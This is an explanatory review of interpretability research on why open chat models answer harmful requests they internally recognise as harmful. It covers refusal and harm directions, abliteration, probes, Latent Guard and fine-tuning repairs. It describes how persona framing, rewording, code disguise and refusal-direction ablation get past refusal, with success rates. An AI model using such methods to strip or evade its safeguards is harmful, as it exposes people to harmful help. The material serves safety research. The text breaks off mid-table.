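# Making Language Models Refuse What They Recognise as Harmful: Fine-Tuning, Steering and Tests of the Repair

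## The harm signal, refusal, and how they come apart

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. It should answer a request for a cake recipe and refuse a request for help with a burglary. Developers teach this largely by showing the model harmful requests alongside refusals, and by rewarding refusals when they compare its replies. Chat models still answer some harmful requests, particularly ones that a user has rewritten to look like something else. They also refuse some harmless requests that only sound dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal.

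Researchers who look inside open models have found that a model can answer a harmful request even when its internal state clearly separates that request from harmless ones. Recognising harm and refusing seem to be partly separate computations, so the connection between them can fail while each still works. Here, "recognise" means only that something in the model's internal state differs reliably between harmful and harmless requests, and it doesn't imply understanding. The harm signal is whatever carries that difference. Almost all the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, since this work needs access to the weights, and nobody has shown how far it applies to the largest commercial systems.

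### Activations, directions and probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector of several thousand numbers, the residual stream. The vector starts as a fixed encoding of the token itself, and every layer adds to it twice. An attention step adds information gathered from this token and earlier ones, and then a small network called an MLP processes the vector on its own and adds the result. For token $i$ at layer $l$:

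$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The model's activations at a given layer and token are the values of this vector. Attention covers only the current token and earlier ones, so a token's vector can reflect all the text up to that point but none of the later text.

That makes two positions in a prompt especially useful. The software around a chat model wraps the user's text in a template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's text, and its vector is the first that can contain information from the whole request. The last template token is the final marker before the reply, and the model computes the first word of its reply from the vector at that token.

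The simplest way to look for a concept in these vectors is to subtract averages. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation $h(x)$ for each request $x$ at one chosen layer and token, and take the difference of means:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in \text{harmful}} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in \text{harmless}} h(x)$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of requests in the two sets. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per token. Two harmful requests land at (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6), and two harmless ones land at (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new request at (5, 5) is scored by its dot product with the unit direction, 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.0. The harmful mean scores 7.8 and the harmless mean 2.8, so the new request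 looks harmful.

A second direction, (4, −3), is at a right angle to (3, 4), so an activation can move any distance along it without changing its harm score. The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle, and −1 if they are opposite.

A probe does a similar job but requires training. It is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations, commonly by logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the activation vector and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC of 1.0 means that the two groups are perfectly linearly separable at that layer (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026).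 A high score shows that the information is present at that layer, but not whether any later layer uses it.

### Steering and fine-tuning

Researchers test what a direction does by steering, which means changing activations along that direction while the model runs, and observing the output. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless request at (1, 3) moves it to (4, 7) and raises its harm score from 3.0 to 8.0. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. The request at (5, 5) scored 7.0, so ablation subtracts 7.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of zero.

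Fine-tuning changes the weights instead, so its effects last beyond a single run. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to fine-tune with fewer trained parameters. It keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains small matrices that add to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million parameters, while a rank-16 LoRA update to it trains about 131,000.

Training a model to refuse can spoil its ordinary answers, and a KL anchor is there to limit the damage. It penalises the new model for drifting from the original model's output probabilities on harmless text. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, a fine-tuning method for tying harm recognition to refusal, average the penalty over reply positions $t$ on harmless prompts:

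$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \operatorname{mean}_t \sum_{w} p_{\text{base}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(w)}$$

The sum runs over possible next tokens $w$. If the original model gives "Sure" a 90% probability and "Sorry" 10% after a request for a cake recipe, and the tuned model gives each 50%, the penalty at that position is about 0.37. The penalty is zero if the two models give the same probabilities.

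### The refusal direction

The idea that refusal has its own direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. From these candidate vectors, they kept the one that best suppressed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little.

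When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at all layers and tokens, the models began to comply with harmful instructions, having previously refused nearly all of the 100 tested. When they added the direction at a single layer, the models refused harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to give three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

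Editing the weights can also make the removal permanent, which users of open models call abliteration. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of requests, compared with 7.0% for the original. The edited Llama 2 7B did so for 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The edit hardly changed general ability. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the edited Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 and the original scored 79.9. But the largest edited model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

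One direction is enough to switch refusal on or off, but later work suggests that a model may have several that would do this. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosines between these directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

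A more serious ambiguity for this subject, which Arditi and colleagues noted themselves, is that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. They could not tell which from their data, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones. A vector that separates harmful from harmless instructions therefore also separates refusal from compliance. The yoga reply is ambiguous in the same way. The added vector may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous, or it may have made the model refuse and give danger as a stock excuse.

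### A separate harm direction

Separating the harm signal from refusal requires harmful requests that models accept or harmless ones that they refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such requests on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first observed that the models refused fewer plainly harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow the user's text. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The request was complete either way, so part of the processing that leads to refusal apparently happens at the template tokens.

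They then built two reference clusters, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. They compared these clusters with harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that they refused. For the answered harmful requests, they drew heavily on a varied benchmark called SORRY-Bench, because the models refused almost everything in the simpler sets. For the refused harmless requests, they used XSTest, a collection of innocent questions with alarming words in them. They scored each request by taking its cosine similarity with the centre of the refused-harmful cluster and subtracting its cosine similarity with the centre of the answered-harmless cluster, so a positive score means the request is nearer to the refused harmful ones.

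| Misfit | At the last instruction token | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Nearer refused harmful requests | Nearer answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Nearer answered harmless requests | Nearer refused harmful requests |

At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses mostly group by whether the request is harmful. At the last template token, they mostly group by whether the model refuses. The first pattern held across all layers in all three models, while the second appeared early in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Both patterns are averages. When Zhao and colleagues plotted single requests in Llama 2, many but far from all of the harmful requests it answered had a positive harm score, so in some cases the harm signal itself was missing.

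Readings at the last instruction token can differ between harmful and harmless requests for reasons unrelated to harm. The vector there starts as the encoding of the token that ends the request, so the two sets would differ if most harmful requests ended in a full stop and most harmless ones in a question mark.

The harm direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the same difference between refused and accepted requests, taken at the last template token. Adding either one can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harm direction produced 94% refusals at its best layer and the refusal direction produced 100%, but the harm direction was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The two directions are quite different, with an average cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison,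 Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine between the refusal direction and the activations of individual requests averaged 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for accepted ones.

The cosine of 0.1 in Llama 2 is some evidence that the harm and refusal directions differ, with two qualifications. First, it is small but above chance. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) puts the chance cosine of two unrelated directions at 0.012 in OLMo-3, another model of about this size. Second, the cosine depends on the layer and token position at which the directions are measured. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that it peaks around layer 12 and falls through the late layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson measured 0.16 between the harm direction and the refusal direction downstream of it, but 0.977 when both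 came from the instruction token, where the two contrasts draw on overlapping requests. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found only weak similarity between harm directions and directions for an attack's success or failure, in attacks spread over several turns.

A low cosine is also weak evidence about whether one signal feeds the other. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took the harm direction for a single category, such as hate or fraud, and removed the part it shared with general harm. The remainder was orthogonal to the general harm direction at that layer, but adding it usually raised the general harm signal in later layers, and by more than adding random directions did. Later layers can rotate one signal into another, so geometry alone cannot show that harm and refusal are separate, and testing this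 requires intervening on the signals.

### The reply-inversion experiment

In the steering results so far, both directions lead to refusal, so the outcome does not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the question so that more perceived harm should produce a yes. They embedded the request in a prompt of the form "User wants to … Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, an example from their slides, the right answer is "No".

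Adding the harm direction to the cake request changed the model's stated judgment of harm to "Certainly", and subtracting it from a harmful request changed the judgment from "Certainly" to "No".

The refusal direction behaved differently. Adding it to a harmless request left the answer at "No", which proves little on its own because "No" was already correct. Subtracting it from a harmless request tended to produce "Certainly", although removing harm from a request should make the answer an even clearer "No". Adding it to a request to make a bomb gave "No", which taken literally means that the request could not cause harm. The last two results make no sense if the direction carries harm, but they fit a direction that pushes the model towards the words it uses to refuse, whatever the question.

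Zhao and colleagues applied the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but they applied the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when applied to the earlier tokens alone. Part of the shift towards "No" may therefore come from steering right next to the answer. Still, the weak effect on the earlier tokens supports their conclusion, since a direction that represented harm should have changed the judgment when applied there. "No" is also an answer rather than a refusal to answer, so the experiment shows that the refusal direction promotes refusal-like words, but not that it carries a decision to decline.

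Attempts to repeat the result have mostly supported it. Reblitz-Richardson flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B with the harm direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harm direction initially flipped 23%, but in a stricter run that compared it with random vectors of equal length, it flipped none and pushed replies slightly towards "safe". Park and colleagues ran the same task with their category-specific remainders on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found that judged harm and refusal can diverge within one model. In Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate and harassment raised "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points and induced refusal in 1.0% of cases, while the remainder for illegal activity raised them by 5.1 points and induced refusal in 7.1%. The evidence for a harm direction that changes judgments of harm is thus strongest in the Qwen family and weaker in Llama.

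### What fine-tuning leaves behind

If harm and refusal are separate, training that destroys refusal might leave the harm signal intact. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data. The harm score of those requests at the last instruction token stayed almost unchanged, however many training examples were used.

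Fine-tuning also preserved a direction that could trigger refusal. At the last template token, the model's activations still differed between the harmful requests it now answered and harmless ones. Adding the direction of that difference to the activations for harmless requests still induced refusal in Zhao and colleagues' tests, though the effect shrank slightly as the training set grew. The model had therefore kept both its harm signal and this direction, but harmful requests no longer tended to trigger refusal. The tests covered one narrow kind of fine-tuning on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and longer or broader training might well erode the harm signal itself. Where the pattern holds, though, a repair does not need to teach the model to recognise harm.

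### What counts as repairing the link

The link between the harm signal and refusal is repaired when changes in the signal cause changes in refusal. Weakening the signal on a request the model refuses, while changing the other activations as little as possible, should then make refusal less likely, and strengthening it on a harmless request should make refusal more likely. Only causal tests can establish this, since a harm score and a refusal rate may rise together because an alarming word in the prompt raises both.

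The link between the harm signal and refusal is a matter of degree, even in unmodified models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched pairs of requests and measured how much of the resulting change in the refusal signal came through the harm direction alone. The share was 0.33 in OLMo-3 7B, 0.38 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. The samples were small, with a few dozen pairs at most for each model, but ordinary refusal seems to depend on harm and on much else. A realistic repair increases the dependence on harm, and every model in the comparison would fail a test that required refusal to respond to harm alone.

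A model can refuse more harmful requests without getting better at refusing what it recognises as harmful. Adding the refusal direction to every prompt, for example, would immediately raise the refusal rate on harmful requests, but the model would also refuse harmless ones, such as questions about yoga. The harm gap is the difference between a model's refusal rates on harmful requests and on matched harmless ones in the same format. A model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 90% of the harmless ones has a gap of 5 points. One that refuses 80% and 5% has a gap of 75 points and is much better repaired, although it answers more harmful requests. Even a wide gap is only indirect evidence that a model refuses because it recognises harm, since the model could be responding to surface cues that happen to differ between the two sets.

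A separate classifier can screen requests and block the harmful ones, sometimes using the model's own activations, as Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard does. This may be good protection when a company runs the model on its own servers. But it also leaves the link between recognising harm and refusing unrepaired, because the model behind the classifier still answers as before. Anyone who downloads open weights can run them without the classifier.

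The distinction between the harm signal and refusal also affects which remedy makes sense. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, applies Zhao and colleagues' separation of the two. If a disguise leaves the harm signal intact and disrupts only its use, the model needs a repair to how it uses that signal to refuse. If the disguise degrades the signal itself, the model needs more or better safety data. Refusal rates look the same in both cases. The study tried to tell them apart with a probe carried over from other prompts, but found the probe defective and withdrew the attempt.

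## Finding which step failed: reading the request, recognising harm, or refusing

To refuse a disguised request because it is harmful, a model has to understand the request, recognise the harm, and refuse on that basis. Any of these steps can fail. It makes sense to test them in order, because a failure at one step makes tests of the later steps hard to interpret.

### What to check, and what to repair

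Reading is the easiest step to check. A tester can put harmless questions into the same disguise as the harmful ones, for example the same code format or language, and see whether the model answers them correctly. If it can't, a low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety, because the model couldn't have helped with a harmful request either. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, created an extreme case when they cut Qwen3 1.7B to a quarter of its layers as a control for their main experiment. The cut model gave real help with 4.7% of harmful requests, compared with 8.9% for the full model. But it solved none of 120 school maths problems, and almost all the replies they scored counted as refusals, whether the request was harmful or harmless.

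A disguise that a small model cannot read may still work on a larger one. Chua and colleagues had a judge score replies to code-disguised requests, with scores rescaled to run from 0 (refused) to 1 (fully harmful). The average was 0.350 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.688 for the 70B version, and 0.417 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.632 for the 72B version. They attributed the increases to larger models understanding attack prompts better, but they did not test understanding directly. The other three attacks scored lower on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one, so size alone cannot explain the results.

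If the model can read the disguised request, the next check is whether a probe can detect from the model's activations that the request is harmful. The probe should be trained on harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise, because if the harmless ones are in plain text, it may only learn to detect the disguise. If the probe can detect harm, the last check is whether the model's activations push its reply towards a refusal.

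| What the checks find | Repair |
|---|---|
| The model cannot read the disguise | None to the link; retest when a later model can read it |
| It reads the disguise, but harm is not decodable | Safety data in that disguise, to build a harm signal |
| Harm is decodable, but the push towards refusal is weak | Fine-tuning or steering that makes refusal follow the harm signal |

Repairing the link between recognising harm and refusing helps only when refusing is the step that failed. If harmful and harmless requests in one disguise produce the same distribution of harm scores, any rule that decides from the score will refuse both at the same rate. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more of both, and the harm gap stays at zero.

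Chua and colleagues ran into this limit with HARC, their fine-tuning method. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the average judge score for reworded requests from 0.470 to 0.060, but for code-disguised ones only from 0.350 to 0.290. They think the second drop was smaller because activations with almost no component along the harm direction produce almost no gradient in training. That doesn't follow from the loss they describe, which depends on a cosine, because a small rotation changes a cosine most when the two vectors are at a right angle. A likelier reason is that their training data contained none of the attack prompts used in the tests, so protection had to carry over through the activations that disguised requests share with plain harmful ones, and code-disguised requests share very little. As a remedy, they suggest including such requests when extracting the directions.

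### How three disguises change the harm and refusal signals

Chua and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt activated the harm direction and the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B, to see what successful attacks do inside the model. They compared persona framing, which gives the model a character to play, with rewording and code disguise. The table gives their results at layer 27 of 32, where the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

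| Prompt | Harm direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewording | Negative | Active |
| Code disguise | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests |

Persona framing seems to break the link between recognising harm and refusing. The harm signal stays active from about layer 12 to layer 28, but the refusal direction does not activate. Code disguise seems to stop the model from recognising harm, since the harm signal stays near zero at every layer. The model may also have failed to read the request, but this is unlikely for the attacks that succeeded, because the harmful replies suggest that it understood what was asked.

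It is harder to tell which step fails when a harmful request is reworded. The harm reading is negative at almost every layer, which Chua and colleagues attribute to the reworded requests resembling educational or safety-minded text. Yet the refusal direction is active and the model answers anyway. If refusal depended on that direction alone, as the ablation experiments of Arditi and colleagues suggest, the model should refuse. The case also contradicts one of Chua and colleagues' summaries of their findings, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

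The refusal direction may be active but too weak to produce a refusal, or the measurement at layer 27 may come after the layers where the direction has most influence. Chua and colleagues built the direction by contrasting harmful with harmless requests, so it may also partly represent harm rather than refusal, as Arditi and colleagues noted of their own direction. The measurements by Chua and colleagues don't distinguish these explanations, so an active refusal direction is poor evidence that a model is about to refuse.

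The pattern is also less clear in Qwen2.5 7B. Requests disguised as code again register as harmless, but in one analysis persona framing and rewording both leave moderate to high readings on both directions. In another, Chua and colleagues describe the harm reading for rewording as negative in both models, so it is unsettled whether rewording removes the harm signal in Qwen.

### The harm signal returns during the reply

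A request that looks harmless to the model can still lead to a reply that does not. Chua and colleagues looked for this by extracting a second pair of directions from the reply itself. They averaged the activations over the first 32 reply tokens, for harmless replies, refusals and harmful replies. Because the model normally refuses harmful requests, they obtained the harmful replies by ablating its refusal direction. Writing $\bar{h}$ for the average activation of each group, the reply-side directions are

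$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{reply}} = \mathrm{normalise}(\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}), \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{reply}} = \mathrm{normalise}(\bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}})$$

where normalising scales each vector to length 1. Under persona framing and rewording, the replies activate the harm direction about as strongly as the replies to plain harmful requests do. This includes the reworded requests whose harm reading was negative before the reply began. Code-disguised requests lead to a weaker signal, though one still distinct from harmless replies. A plausible reason is that the reply spells out what the request concealed, so the model now has plainly harmful text to read, while a reply written as code stays partly disguised.

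The refusal direction also becomes active during these replies, even though the model is complying. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a refusal signal that arrives too late to change a reply already under way. It could equally mean that the direction is an imperfect measure of refusal, the same doubt that arose with rewording. The plot may also make the signal look stronger than it is, because the researchers measured each type of prompt at the reply token where its reading was highest.

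Still, when the request produces no harm signal, a repair can use one that appears in the reply. The model would then have to stop partway through its answer, when it may already have written some harmful text. For this reason, HARC trains on both the request and the reply.

### Measuring whether the model writes refusal

Rather than measure a refusal direction, Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured how much each part of a model raises the odds of refusal words. They take the activation $h$ at the position that predicts the next token and convert it into logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. With $z_w(h)$ as the logit of token $w$, $R$ as a set of refusal tokens and $C$ as a set of compliance tokens, the refusal evidence is

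$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

They compute the refusal evidence before and after each attention step and each MLP. The refusal writing score of the MLP at layer $l$ is the change that it makes:

$$\mathrm{RWS}_l^{\mathrm{MLP}} = \mathrm{RES}\big(x^{(l+1)}\big) - \mathrm{RES}\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}\big)$$

Suppose "Sorry" is the only refusal token and "Sure" the only compliance token. On a harmful request, their logits are 2 and 3 before the MLP and 5 and 2 after it. The refusal evidence goes from −1 to 3, so the writing score is 4. "Sorry" goes from about 0.37 times as likely as "Sure" to about 20 times as likely. If the same MLP raises the evidence from −2 to −1 on a harmless request, its score there is 1. The harm-selective part is the difference between the two scores, 4 − 1 = 3. An MLP that pushed every reply towards refusal by the same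 amount would have a difference of zero.

To measure recognition, Weng and colleagues trained probes on what each attention step and each MLP adds to the residual stream. They applied both measures to 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model, trained only to predict text, and the instruct model its developers made from it by post-training.

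The probes could already separate harmful from harmless requests in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve them. Harm information was clearer in attention updates than in MLP updates in all 36 models, especially in early layers. Post-training changed refusal writing much more. The MLPs' harm-selective refusal writing, summed over layers, rose in all 18 base-instruct pairs, while attention's rose in only 12. The rise was also specific to refusal, since the MLPs' effect on refusal words grew from 1.10 times their effect on matched sets of unrelated words in the base models to 4.20 times in the instruct models. This suggests that post-training mostly teaches a model to act on a harm signal it already has.

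Instruction tuning also seems to move refusal writing to later layers. The median share of positive MLP writing in the final quarter of the layers rose from 23% in the base models to 64% in the instruct models, but only the instruct models were given prompts in a chat template. When Weng and colleagues gave both versions of six models identical plain text and measured at the same token, MLP writing again rose in all six pairs, but the late share rose in only two. The increase in MLP writing is therefore well supported, while the shift to later layers depends partly on the prompt format.

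In six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer, harm remained decodable throughout the reasoning, but the MLP layers wrote only a weak refusal signal until just before the answer. A check made halfway through the reasoning could therefore wrongly suggest that the link between recognising harm and refusing had failed.

An experiment by Weng and colleagues supports the idea that attention passes harm information to the MLPs. When they copied attention updates from harmful requests into matched harmless ones, Gemma 4 12B refused 58 of 100 harmless requests instead of 14. Restoring the original updates of some later MLPs reduced this to 16. In a control on three models, restoring MLP updates undid 26.5% to 82.8% of the shift in refusal evidence, while restoring attention updates at the same layers undid at most 19.2% and made the shift larger in two models. But copying attention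 updates had little effect on the behaviour of Qwen3.5 9B, so the route is not equally clear in every model.

The same measures lead to a different diagnosis for reworded requests. Weng and colleagues averaged the recognition and writing scores over selected layers and compared several attacks in three models. Reworded requests kept some of the harm signal but produced little refusal writing, so the failure was in the link between recognising harm and refusing. Chua and colleagues found close to the reverse in Llama, where the harm signal was negative and the refusal signal was active. The methods differ enough that both results could be right. A probe trained on attention updates can pick up harm information that a single direction in the residual stream misses, and a direction can be active without making refusal words more likely. The writing score is the better guide for choosing a repair,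 because it measures the words the model is about to produce. It is worth trying a probe as well as a fixed direction before accepting that a reworded request has no harm signal.

Over-refusal also needs to be traced to the step that failed. Harmless requests that the models refused had higher recognition scores, on average, than similar ones they answered, though lower scores than plainly harmful requests. Strengthening the link between recognition and refusal could make such refusals more common, because the model would act more strongly on a mistaken harm signal.

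### When refusal fails in one language

Many models refuse some harmful requests in English but answer the same requests in languages with less training data. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in Indian languages. This may be because models recognise harm less well in those languages.

Kompella and Mahajan tested this mainly in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces a single MLP with many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. They translated 100 pairs of harmful and closely matched harmless requests into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and extracted a harm direction for English and for each of these languages. At layer 11 of 19, the English direction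 had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with each other. The model evidently represents harm in much the same way in all six languages.

The languages diverge later in the network. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use best tracked whether a request was harmful. The overlap between the English and Indian-language lists, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.43 at layer 11 to 0.03 at the last layer, which is about the level expected by chance. The model may therefore use different experts in each language to get from recognising harm to refusing, so training on English refusals may leave refusal weak in the other languages. This evidence is correlational, and they did not show that the difference in experts causes the gap in refusal.

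They conclude that the gap is not a failure to detect harm. This is right about the direction that represents harm, but less certain about the strength of the signal. The difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and the English probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate. Adding the harm direction while the model generates restores many of the missing refusals, but it would do so whether the harm signal was weak or its link to refusal was broken. Anyone repairing such a gap should probably strengthen that link, then check that refusal also responds to the weaker harm signal in those languages.

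### Losing refusal without losing recognition

Refusal can also fail on requests that are not disguised or put into another language. Recurrent-depth models run one block of layers several times, and whoever runs the model can choose fewer loops to save money. Azizi and colleagues tried this with Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which normally runs four loops. After one loop, a probe still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.986 at full depth, but the harm gap fell from 82.7 points to 13.3. Accuracy on school maths also fell, from 77.5% to 30.8%, so running one loop damages more than refusal. With two loops, a more realistic saving, maths accuracy was 69.2%, but the model gave real help with 20.5% of harmful requests, up from 3.8%.

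The refusal direction after one loop had a cosine similarity of only 0.486 with the direction at full depth. When Azizi and colleagues scored the one-loop activations along the full-depth direction, the AUC for telling harmful from harmless requests dropped to 0.887. Using a direction found under other conditions can therefore understate how much information about harm a model has, and the same may be true when a direction found on plain requests is used on disguised ones. Refusal is not always the first ability to weaken, though. With two of its 28 layers removed, the ordinary model Qwen3 1.7B kept 89% of its harm gap but only 63% of its maths accuracy.

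Writing harmful answers is another ability that a model can lose separately. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, choosing those that contributed most to harmful replies and little to ordinary tasks. The pruned models produced far less harmful content under attack, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal. They could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, but to measure this, the researchers had to start the models' replies for them, because the models otherwise often refused even to discuss harm. The pruned models also refused harmless requests more often.

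A model's attack success rate may fall because the model has become worse at writing harmful answers, even if it is no better at refusing requests it recognises as harmful. Orgad and colleagues largely restored the harmful answers by fine-tuning their pruned models on harmful examples, which suggests that the models had kept the underlying knowledge.

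## Choosing a harm signal that is not a refusal signal

Making refusal follow a harm signal only helps if the signal still works when refusal fails. Ordinary requests test this poorly because harm and refusal nearly always coincide in them, so a probe can classify them almost perfectly by detecting that the model is about to refuse. When a persuasive rewording then suppresses refusal, the probe's output drops too. Training a model to refuse whenever such a probe fires would therefore only teach it to refuse requests it already refuses.

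### Judgment and plan

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe a harm score as a mixture of two parts. The judgment $J$ reflects features of the request that bear on harm, such as its topic and the act it asks for. The plan $P$ reflects how likely the model is to refuse. For model $m$ and request $x$, with weights $a_m$ and $b_m$ and noise $\varepsilon$:

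$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon$$

Suppose a harm score gives a weight of 0.2 to the model's judgment that a request is harmful and 0.8 to its plan to refuse. A plain harmful request with a judgment of 0.9 and a plan of 0.95 scores 0.94. A persuasive rewording might lower the judgment only to 0.8 but cut the plan to 0.05, and the score drops to 0.20. A harmless request that the model wrongly refuses, with a judgment of 0.2 and a plan of 0.9, scores 0.76. The score would look excellent on plain requests but fail on the ones that matter, where the judgment and the plan disagree.

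Nobody can read the two weights off a score, because the judgment and the plan both depend on the same request.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues designed Latent Guard to use the judgment. It takes its reading at the last instruction token, where requests group mostly by harm. They averaged the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests at each layer to get two centres, $\mu_l^{+}$ and $\mu_l^{-}$. A new request's score is the same difference of cosine similarities as in their clustering test, averaged over all $L$ layers:

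$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_l(x), \mu_l^{+}\big) - \cos\big(h_l(x), \mu_l^{-}\big)\Big]$$

Latent Guard flags the request if the result is positive. It needs no second model, and the score is ready before the reply begins.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that Meta trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with Latent Guard first. An adversarial suffix is a string of odd text at the end of a request, and an attack template is a ready-made prompt with a slot for the request.

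| Requests | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with adversarial suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, persuasively reworded | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, in an attack template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Plain harmful, but answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless, but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

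Latent Guard does better in 11 of the 15 comparisons. But the three attack rows contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them. The harmless requests are plainly worded questions, so the table doesn't show how often Latent Guard flags a harmless request in an attack template.

### Using disagreement between models

If one model refuses a request and another answers it, the harmfulness of the request can't explain the difference. Mishra and colleagues used this to detect the plan. For models A and B, they took the requests that exactly one of them refused. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUC of A's score for A's own refusals on those requests, and $\pi_{BA}$ the AUC of B's score for B's refusals. The disagreement statistic is

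$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Here is a small example with four requests.

| Request | Refused by | Score shared by both models | A's own score | B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
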